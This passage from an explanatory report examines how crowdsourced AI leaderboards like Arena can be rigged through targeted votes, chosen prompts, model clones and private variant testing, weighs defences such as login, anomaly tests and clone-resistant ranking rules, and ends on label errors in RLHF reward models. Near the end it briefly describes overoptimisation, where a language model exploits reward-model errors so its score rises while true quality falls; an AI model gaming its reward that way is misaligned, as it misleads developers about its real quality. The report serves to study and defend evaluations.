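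Suppose the target is just behind a rival, and each has 4,000 votes, as in the earlier example. If the rival loses one extra vote to an equally strong third model, its score falls by about 0.11 points. This narrows the gap as much as an extra win for the target over an equally strong third model. An attacker who also votes against the rival therefore has about twice as many useful comparisons. To move the target up many places, the attacker can vote against any higher-ranked model that appears.

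A vote can also have a smaller, indirect effect on the target's score. If the vote raises the score of a model that the target has often beaten, the fit predicts fewer wins for the target than it actually has. The target's score must then rise slightly until predicted and actual wins match.

Min and colleagues tested both approaches on about 1.7 million votes and 129 models. The table gives average gains for six target models, whose average starting rank was 92nd.

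| Comparisons used | Places gained, voting only on the target | Places gained, voting on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

In another test the target never appeared in the rigged comparisons at all, and it still rose five or six places.

According to the paper's abstract, improving a model's ranking takes "only hundreds" of rigged votes. That is plausible for a single place in a crowded part of the list, but these averages are about 1,000 votes a place for the first five places and more after that. Well-known models were also harder to move. Across 22 of them, the average gain was about two places, and GPT-4o mini, which ranked fourth, did not move.

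Honest votes cast at the same time gave little protection. Adding 100,000 of them lowered the target by only about one place, because they diluted the rigged votes without counteracting them. Withholding the vote records might not help much either. In the main test, an attacker who used only the published scores did almost as well as one with the full record. In a smaller test with 25 models and imperfect recognition, the average gain was three places without the record and five with it.

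An attacker could succeed with fewer votes than these counts. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a method that chooses each vote to narrow the gap between the target and the model it must pass next. Across seven datasets, it moved models into or out of a top-k set with about 74 rigged votes on average, compared with 92 for the method of Min and colleagues.

### Chosen prompts and added copies

Fleisig and colleagues added two tactics that don't require recognising any model. They used about 100,000 votes on 55 models and allowed the attacker up to 10,000 extra votes, ten extra models, or both.

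| Tactic | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Strategic voting on every comparison | 20 places |
| Prompts chosen to suit the target | 15 places |
| Added copies of another model | 15 places |
| Added copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places |

These are the best results for any model, and they come from a large budget of 10,000 votes, a tenth of this record. The 5,000 votes in the test by Min and colleagues were only 0.3% of their record. Still, strategic voting lifted 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places and put eight in the top five. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

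Strategic voting or added copies most easily moved models that scored just below a cluster of others, since a small rise in score moves them past several at once.

#### Prompts

A voter who knows that a model is unusually good at Hungarian can write only Hungarian prompts and vote honestly on each one. The vote data then contain far more Hungarian than ordinary users would write. In the simulation, Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and Croatian prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd.

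The gains for rare languages are probably too large. Fleisig and colleagues created the extra votes by copying existing ones, and they included any language with at least 20 votes. If a model happened to do well in 20 comparisons, 10,000 copied votes would repeat that luck 500 times, whereas new votes on a live site would average it out. The study's regression is consistent with this, since models gained more when their best language had fewer votes.

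But luck in tiny samples is unlikely to fully explain the gains. When the researchers grouped prompts by broad traits, such as whether they called for creativity or mathematics, the largest gain was still 14 places.

#### Copies of another model

Adding copies of a third model, C, helps the target if the target beats C more often than its rivals do. With 55 equally sampled models, about 1.9% of each model's votes are against C. Adding ten copies raises the share against C or a copy to 17%. If the target wins 80% of these votes and a rival wins 60%, the difference adds 0.4 percentage points to the target's lead in average win rate without the copies and 3.4 points with them. For models near the middle of the ranking, this 3-point increase equals about 20 Elo points.

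The largest gain was from 19th to fourth, but most models rose one to seven places. Here too, the researchers gave each copy the same results as the original, so any luck in C's record counted eleven times, whereas a real copy would collect fresh votes.

The 45-place gain from combining copies with chosen prompts is an extreme case, as only nine models gained more than ten places this way. In a list of 55, a gain of that size moves a model from 46th or lower into the top ten.

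### Clones when all voters share one standard

Adding copies of another model works best when models have particular strengths or voters have different tastes. Hays and colleagues prove that a provider can benefit from submitting clones of its own model even if all voters share one standard and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

If ten providers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of ranking first. If one provider submits two copies instead, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, and with five copies it rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy collects its own votes, so one of them is likely, by luck, to score higher than a single submission would.

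If each score has a standard error of 6 points, the better of two copies of a model will on average score about 3 points above the model's true strength, and the best of five about 7 points above it. Neighbours in Arena's top twenty were about three points apart on average, so this error would raise the model by roughly one or two places there.

A clone also has a "new competitor" effect. Its matches against the other models shift all the fitted scores, which can help or hurt the provider. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes on each pair. The lottery ticket effect then outweighs it for any model with a real but uncertain chance of topping a list that matters to its provider. A model that is sure to win or lose gains nothing from a clone.

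To estimate the size of the benefit, the researchers treated the scores on Arena's largest lists on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes from them. They compared the rank of a model submitted once with the rank of its best copy. On the lists for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. These lists have fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, so luck matters more. On the main text list, the gains were much smaller and nearly disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

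The simulation may understate the gains because random error in the published scores tends to make models look further apart than they are. Even so, cloning seems more useful for climbing a specialised list than for taking first place overall.

### Ranking rules that resist copies

To ban clones, an arena would have to recognise them, and a provider can make small changes to a copy. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without knowing which models are clones. Each provider ranks its own models, and the arena fits the scores as usual. If a model scores higher than one that its provider ranked above it, the arena lowers its score to the lowest score among all the models that the provider ranked above it.

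Suppose a provider submits two copies of a model, X and Y, and has to rank them before seeing their scores. It ranks X first. If X scores 1,506 and Y scores 1,494, both keep their scores. If X scores 1,494 and Y scores 1,506, Y's score drops to 1,494. The provider's best score is X's in both cases, so submitting Y doesn't give it a second chance at a high score.

The new competitor effect remains, because Y's votes still enter the fit. The most a provider can gain by doing anything other than submitting each model once is O(1/√s), where s is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes per pair halves the limit. The proof requires many models and gives no value for the constant, so we can't use it to calculate how many places a provider could still gain on a particular arena. In the simulations, the average gain from a clone was about zero, although a few models still rose by up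 to two places.

#### Reliance on the providers' own rankings

If providers rank their models correctly, the rule either reduces the largest error in the scores or leaves it unchanged. In simulations, it also brought the overall order closer to the true one, even when providers made moderate mistakes. This advantage disappeared only when their rankings were very inaccurate.

A provider that wrongly ranks a weak model above its best one lowers the best one's position, and no number of votes will correct this. A provider may also misrank its models on purpose. Suppose it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and only the open-weight model has a chance of topping a list. If the provider ranked the closed model first, that model's bad luck could lower the open-weight model's position too, so the provider may rank the open-weight model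 first.

Hays and colleagues offer a variant for each problem. One applies a provider's ranking only to models whose confidence intervals overlap, so a mistake can be corrected with enough votes. The other applies the rule separately within each list. This removes the reason to lie, but two models may appear in different orders on different lists.

More seriously, the proof assumes that all models are submitted at the same time. On a working arena, a provider could submit a clone, wait for its score, then submit another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scores well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem open. The rule also compares only models from the same provider, so it would not stop someone from adding copies of another company's model.

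#### Harmonic reweighting

Fleisig and colleagues tried a different remedy, based on a version of the Borda count that Nauru uses in elections. A voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on, so adding candidates near the bottom changes little. To adapt this to an arena, the researchers first rank the models by how many rivals each one beats. They then multiply each model's wins by a weight that depends on its rank r in that list:

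weight of a win = (1 − β) + β/r

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary fit, and higher values reduce the influence of low-ranked models' wins.

| β | Largest gain from added copies | Average gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

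The researchers preferred a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 lowers both, but less sharply. They chose β using the same votes they tested it on, so a different value might work better on other data.

The weights also distort the scores. At β = 0.75, a win by the model in first place counts as 1 and a win by the model in second counts as 0.625. If the two models split their direct votes evenly, the weighted record is 62 to 38 in favor of the first, a gap of about 80 Elo points. A narrow lead in the preliminary ranking can therefore become a large lead in the final one.

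Some voting rules resist clones in theory. Under Ranked Pairs, for example, adding a clone doesn't change the winner if every voter's full ranking is known. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested Ranked Pairs and other ranking methods on simulated data that arrived gradually. Ranking errors generally increased after the researchers cloned one of eight competitors, so a guarantee that assumes complete rankings may not hold in an arena with limited votes.

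### How well the simulations match a working arena

These studies used vote files that are smaller or older than Arena's current records. The main text list now has more than five million votes, according to Fleisig and colleagues, about 50 times as many as the file they used. When they varied the size of their file from a quarter to twice the original, rigging the same share of votes produced about the same gain. The number of rigged votes needed for a given gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, as the theory predicts when the gaps between models stay fixed.

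On that basis, their budget of 10,000 votes would become about 500,000 on the main text list. But extending the pattern to five million votes is an extrapolation, because the researchers created their larger records by resampling the same votes. The original figures are more relevant to specialised lists such as code and search, which have around 100,000 votes.

Models would also be harder to recognise on a live site, where new ones keep arriving. When Min and colleagues made the models in half of all comparisons unrecognisable, the gain from voting on every comparison fell to between four and six places. A provider has an advantage because it knows its own model's habits better than an outsider does.

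The biggest unknown is how many rigged votes Arena would catch. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported that the site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding login and further tests to tell people from bots. Outsiders can't inspect these systems, so the simulated counts include only the votes that must get past them. An attacker might have to cast many more. The Arena team said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, though some may have gone undetected.

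### What each defence stops

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

total cost = accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of learning to recognise the target

An action is a vote or a viewed comparison, whichever the arena limits. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so only the last term matters. The researchers estimated it at no more than $440.

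| Defence | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Login | One person posing as many voters | Hired or coordinated voters |
| Rate limits | Thousands of comparisons from one account | Attacks spread over many accounts |
| Anomaly tests | Crude or repetitive voting patterns | Rigged votes mixed with ordinary ones |
| Prompt stratification | A flood of prompts of one kind | Rigged votes on ordinary prompts |

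#### Login and rate limits

Login requirements and rate limits work best together, because a limit on each account does little if new accounts are easy to create. Suppose each account can view 100 comparisons. In the tests by Min and colleagues, an attacker who votes only on the target model needs 20,000 comparisons, and therefore 200 accounts, to raise it five places. An attacker who votes on every comparison needs 5,000 comparisons and 50 accounts for the same gain. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first by voting only on the target would take 2,060 accounts.

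Requiring login could also bias the ranking, because people willing to sign in may have different preferences from those who are not. It would do little against a group of real people who agree to favour one model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no arena can fully stop an attacker who can afford to hire many voters.

Fleisig and colleagues also recommend preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting. This measure is aimed at attackers who skip comparisons until a particular model appears, and it doesn't affect those who vote on every comparison.

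#### Anomaly tests

An arena can compare each user's votes with those the current scores predict for an ordinary user. Huang, Nasr and colleagues flag a user if honest voting would produce such an unusual record less than 1% of the time. Their test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those comparisons. The arena could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone who votes according to them stands out, but larger changes make the public ranking less accurate.

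Min and colleagues found similar limits. Suspending users who gave the same verdict 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A statistical test like the one above also caught an attacker who voted on every comparison, used the full vote record, and made no effort to hide. But when this attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that uses only the published scores was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

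A 1% threshold could also wrongly flag almost 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the record, and more if people's tastes differ, because the test treats the average taste as normal. Users in the record cast only 3.5 votes each on average, which is too few to reveal much about most of them.

Filtering individual votes avoids the need to judge users. Min and colleagues discarded every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning according to the scores. This reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. But the filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model, which would make strong models look unbeatable against weak ones and exaggerate the gaps between them.

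#### Prompt stratification

The first three defences do little against someone who writes unusual prompts and votes honestly. Stratification sorts prompts into groups, such as languages or topics, and controls how much each group counts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting the groups evenly, so that thousands of extra Hungarian prompts would not increase the weight of Hungarian.

Weighting all groups equally would make small groups a new target for manipulation. If 40 languages counted equally and one had only 20 of 100,000 votes, each vote in that language would carry 125 times the average weight. A few rigged votes there could then do more damage than they do now. Fixing each group's weight at its usual share of prompts would block a sudden flood without giving rare languages so much power, but it wouldn't block a flood of prompts of a kind that the arena doesn't track.

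None of these four defences stops a provider from submitting copies. To prevent that, an arena has to limit submissions or change how it ranks models. It can also make small gains less valuable by treating models as tied unless their confidence intervals are clearly separate, since the audit by Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed far more changes to separate two intervals than to swap two scores.

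## What has been observed on working leaderboards

On 22 November 2026, the main text list published by Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Since August 2025, that total has included votes on models that Arena no longer lists. A version of Arena's list from mid-November also gives the uncertainty of each score. With names matched from the list that Arena (2026) showed on 18 November and the one of 22 November, the top ten were:

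| Place | Model | Score and interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
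| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

Only one pair of adjacent models in this table is clearly separated. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 11 points, or about 2.8 standard errors of the gap. Carbon's lead over Argon is 0.7 standard errors, and no other gap between adjacent models reaches 1.5. Fourth and tenth place are ten points apart, so the fourth model should win about 51% of votes against the tenth.

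The leader's score is the least certain of the ten because the model is new and has the fewest votes. Scores on narrower lists are even less certain. On Arena's list for hard English prompts, the leader had 1,022 votes, an interval of ±19 points and a rank spread from 1st to 13th.

### Whether the older audits carry over

The audit in which deleting two votes changed the leader used 57,477 votes, less than 1% of Arena's present total. The earlier formula for the effect of one vote gives a rough estimate of how many deletions it would take to change the leader now. Carbon's interval implies that deleting one of its wins over an equally strong model would lower its score by about 0.07 points, so erasing its four-point lead would take about 50 deletions. That is 1.2% of Carbon's votes and less than 0.001% of all votes on the list.

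Moving Muse Wonder above Argon would require deleting about 400 of Muse Wonder's losses to equally strong models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 have the same rounded score, so deleting a few votes might swap them. The two-vote result therefore doesn't apply to the current leader, but near ties as close as the one that produced it still occur lower in the ranking.

These are estimates, because Arena's weights and style adjustments change how much each vote affects the rankings. Outsiders can't replace them with an exact search because Arena publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes.

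### Private testing of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed outside examination of Arena. It combines records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models are ranked on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear unusually rarely.

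Arena lets providers test unreleased models under code names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 live comparisons, including the models' answers about their own identity, and used them to trace the code names to providers. They counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had told only some providers about private testing.

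In its published response, Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. That policy (LMSYS, 2024) limited the public list to publicly released models. But Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing text was unclear about this.

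The two sides also disagree about Cohere's own access. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four on the main list, all submitted for their experiment, and say Cohere had tested none before. More tests by Cohere in 2025 wouldn't show what smaller providers knew in 2024, which remains in dispute.

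### What choosing the best variant is worth

A provider that tests several variants and releases the one with the highest score benefits from luck as well as quality. Suppose all N variants are equally good and their scores contain independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard error of σ. Then

expected best score = true score + c × σ

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. Against equally strong opponents, σ is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

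| Variants tested | c | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points. Arena calls the effect minimal, but ten points separated fourth and tenth place on the November list.

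Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. By the formula above, these gains would require scores to have standard deviations of 65 and 27 points respectively, both far larger than random voting error.

Arena made a similar objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed and that they had mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena sees no problem in the real differences, because the purpose of a benchmark is to find the best model.

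Real variants differ in strength, so a provider that picks the top scorer usually gains from both true strength and luck. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the best of ten will score about 18 points above the average variant. About 13 of those points are real and 5 are luck. But even the 13 points reflect only what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues object that a provider able to choose among many variants can overtake a provider that has better models but submits only once.

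A lucky gain in score shrinks as new votes arrive. If the test votes still count toward the score, a lucky gain of 10 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 5 after 6,000 and 1 after 30,000. Arena could remove the gain immediately by discarding the test votes. It discarded early votes in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four specialised lists using only votes cast since the start of that month.

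In its response, Arena proposed marking an anonymously tested model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for every released model that it had tested anonymously. The tag stays until there are "enough fresh votes", without the policy specifying a number.

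#### Two identical copies

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of luck on the live site. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

Each score had an interval of roughly ±21 points, so the standard error of the gap was about 15. Two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise, as Hays and colleagues also note. But a provider that releases only the higher-scoring copy gains four places from that noise, and a list sorted by score presents the gain as a real difference.

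The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which they had considered for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in what voters liked.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%. One model from each of these companies appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on the day it was shown most, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

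Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and gave the correct number as 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that publish their weights but not everything else, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Extra votes narrow a model's confidence interval but don't by themselves raise its score. The larger concern is that they provide training material. A provider that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives, whereas one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

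To estimate the value of such data, they trained three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. An AI model then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
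| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters gives no evidence of gains on its live leaderboard. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can improve answers to Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge. But it can't show how many places a leading provider would gain, because such a provider already has plenty of similar data and the AI judge may favor different qualities than human voters do.

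Arena's stated sampling policy has since moved towards treating models equally. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) listed showing new and leading models more often as an exception to uniform sampling. The later version removes that example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

### Models that disappear

Arena stops showing older models to make room for new ones. Singh and colleagues found that it had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though its public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

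Retiring a model from a leaderboard can change the order of the remaining models if users' prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Model B won 90% of its contests with model D on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring D at the halfway point let B keep its early wins and avoid the later losses. B and C moved up the ranking, and A moved down.

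The simulation uses invented win rates, so it doesn't measure the error in Arena's ranking. But Arena's prompts did change, with English falling from more than 80% of them in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. That change matters most when comparing models from different years. The top ten models in November 2026 all joined the list that year, so they have faced more similar prompts and opponents.

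### Which recommendations Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The policy that Arena now publishes follows some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score | Providers receive the results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, with no stated limit beyond Arena's capacity |
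| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Favour pairs of models whose scores are uncertain when sampling | Typically uniform sampling of public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list of models retired from comparisons |

Arena has become more open about retirement and testing, but it hasn't ended selective disclosure. Readers can see that a score is preliminary, but not how many unreleased variants from the same provider the model outscored. Publishing that number would let readers estimate how much luck raised the score, without revealing anything else about the unreleased models. The policy is stricter for models that are already public. Once testing begins, the provider can't stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

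### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest known case of a misleading rank on Arena came from the version of the model entered, not from luck or false votes. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because the model they could download seemed worse than several ranked below it. According to a news article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

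Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so competes with crowdsourced votes, describes that version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

Arena now ranks the released version of Maverick 260th. Much of the fall from the customised version's second place is due to newer models, so it is fairer to compare Maverick with models from the same period. GPT-4.5 Preview, released in February 2025, is 96th, and a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o is 101st. In mid-November, the released Maverick scored 1,327, which was 118 points below GPT-4.5 Preview's 1,445. The customised version was at least competitive with both OpenAI models when it took second place.

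Customising the model therefore appears to have raised its score by around 100 points, several times the gain possible from luck, even with 50 variants. The voters may have reported their preferences accurately, but the rank misled people because it belonged to a model they couldn't use.

Arena said at the time that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its rules. A provider that wants a rank before public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make it generally available within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The rule depends on someone noticing the difference, as users did with Maverick.

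### Style control

Arena's other protection against models tuned to look good is style control, which LMSYS introduced in 2024. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in the length of the two answers and in their use of headings, lists and bold text:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ...)))

Each z measures how much more of one style feature A's answer has than B's, and each β is the advantage voters give that feature. The fit estimates the β values together with the models' scores. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the β for length accounts for that advantage, and a model gets less credit for winning with a longer answer.

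Style control reflects a decision about what the score should measure, and it moves some models a long way. Arena's list without style control from late October 2026 placed Gemini 2.5 Pro 42nd and GPT-4.5 Preview 125th, 41 points apart. On the mid-November list with style control, they were 90th and 91st, both with 1,445 points. The lists are about three weeks apart, but new votes don't explain the change, because GPT-4.5 Preview had 14,547 votes on both lists and Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 125,000 on both.

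Neither list is simply correct. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains useful information that the shorter one lacks, and the fit can't separate these two effects. Style control can therefore penalise a model for helpful detail. It also doesn't adjust for qualities that are harder to count, such as flattery, humour and a confident tone, and it doesn't measure whether an answer is true.

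The size of the style effect also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style influenced votes differently on its leaderboard for models that search the web. It went back to ranking those models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while it studied the difference.

Whether ties are counted also changes the scores. Excluding them leaves Carbon with 3,309 votes in Arena's figures, so about 23% of its votes were ties. Without ties, the gap between first and tenth place widens from 29 points to 36, but Carbon's lead over Argon narrows from four points to three.

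### A ranking business with customers on the list

Arena began as a university research project and is now a company that sells evaluations to some of the providers it ranks. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January to $100 million in June. Since September 2025, it has sold detailed analyses based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses.

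Arena said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, and that it had begun to fill this role. In an earlier introduction, the company, then called LMArena, said that it applies the same rules to all models.

There is no public evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank. Arena has a commercial reason to stay neutral, since a ranking that customers could buy would lose its value to everyone else. But Arena makes many of the decisions that affect ranks, including when to retire a model, which votes to filter out and how to adjust for style, and its customers have a stake in those decisions. Outsiders can check the calculation because the code is open, but they have only a fraction of the votes, so they can't reproduce the current ranking or check what the filters removed.

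### Whether anyone has rigged the votes

There appears to be no publicly documented case of large-scale vote rigging on Arena. Arena filters out users with anomalous voting patterns, and it describes them as voting arbitrarily rather than trying to promote a model.

This silence is some evidence against a crude attack that pushed a weak model far up the list, because users would probably notice, as they did with Maverick, but it is very weak evidence against a small attack. Gemini 4 Argon's score would rise by five points with about 270 extra wins over equally strong models, which is 1.3% of its votes. Nobody could detect that change from the published scores alone, because it is no larger than the uncertainty Arena already reports for the model's score.

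Arena can look for such an attack in its account and voting records, but it doesn't publish how many votes its filter removes or which models those votes favoured. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether nobody has attacked the leaderboard, the filter has blocked every attack, or some attacks have got through. Providers may also have had little reason to risk an attack, since the rules allow them to test several variants of a model, which can gain them a similar number of points.

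## What fragile preferences do to reward models

Developers also use preference votes to train language models, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show raters two answers to a prompt, record each choice as a label, and use the labels to fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

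Reward models rest on the same Bradley-Terry formula as arena rankings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard training loss from it:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts the difference in scores into the predicted chance of the recorded choice. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two units higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two units lower. Minimising the total loss is the same as maximum likelihood, so how strongly a label moves the two scores again depends on its surprise. The surprise is 0.12 when the chosen answer is two units ahead and 0.88 when it is two units behind.

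Raters compare only answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding the same amount to every answer's score on one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. We therefore cannot learn from the labels whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

### What carries over from leaderboards

| | Leaderboard | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
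| Result of the fit | One score per model | A network that can score any answer |
| Votes | Thousands per model | Usually one per pair of answers |
| Items without votes | None | Nearly every answer it will score |
| Use | People read the order | Training pushes another model towards high scores |

Two votes could change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena because two models were almost tied and the ranking shows only their order. That isn't direct evidence about reward models, which score responses instead of ranking models. Two labels among 100,000 would probably change a reward model's scores less than retraining it with a different random seed.

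With only one vote per pair, a reward model has no second vote to cancel a mistake, so it has to average over similar pairs. Disagreement between raters still pushes its scores towards the Borda order, which ranks answers by how often they beat the others and so depends on which answers are in the data.

Training can also magnify small differences in score. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and Raheja and Pochhi give the best possible result under that penalty:

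new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and raters prefer the first 55% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give the first answer 88% of the time. If wrong labels turned the gap into −0.2, it would give the first answer only 12% of the time. The model would behave very differently, although the average rater would lose little because the two answers are nearly tied.

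Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, which is enough to pick the best of several. Under the formula above, the size of each gap between scores matters too.

Errors also matter more when another model is trained to exploit them. Raheja and Pochhi describe overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the language model moves away from its original behaviour, while the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls. Answers that the reward model overrates may be rare in the original data but common among the highest-scoring ones.

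### How many labels are wrong

Much of the research on label errors uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs. Some of its raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an error-detection program on five preference datasets. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 1% to 6% in the other three.

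The two high figures probably overstate the errors. The program examined 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of pairs, which suggests that it evaluated each answer separately. It might therefore flag a poor answer that was correctly labeled as the better of the two.

A human check found fewer errors. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people re-examine 100 random labels from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The reviewers judged 13 labels wrong and 69 correct, and called the other 18 pairs ties. (Min, Lee and colleagues are not the Min group that simulated vote rigging.)

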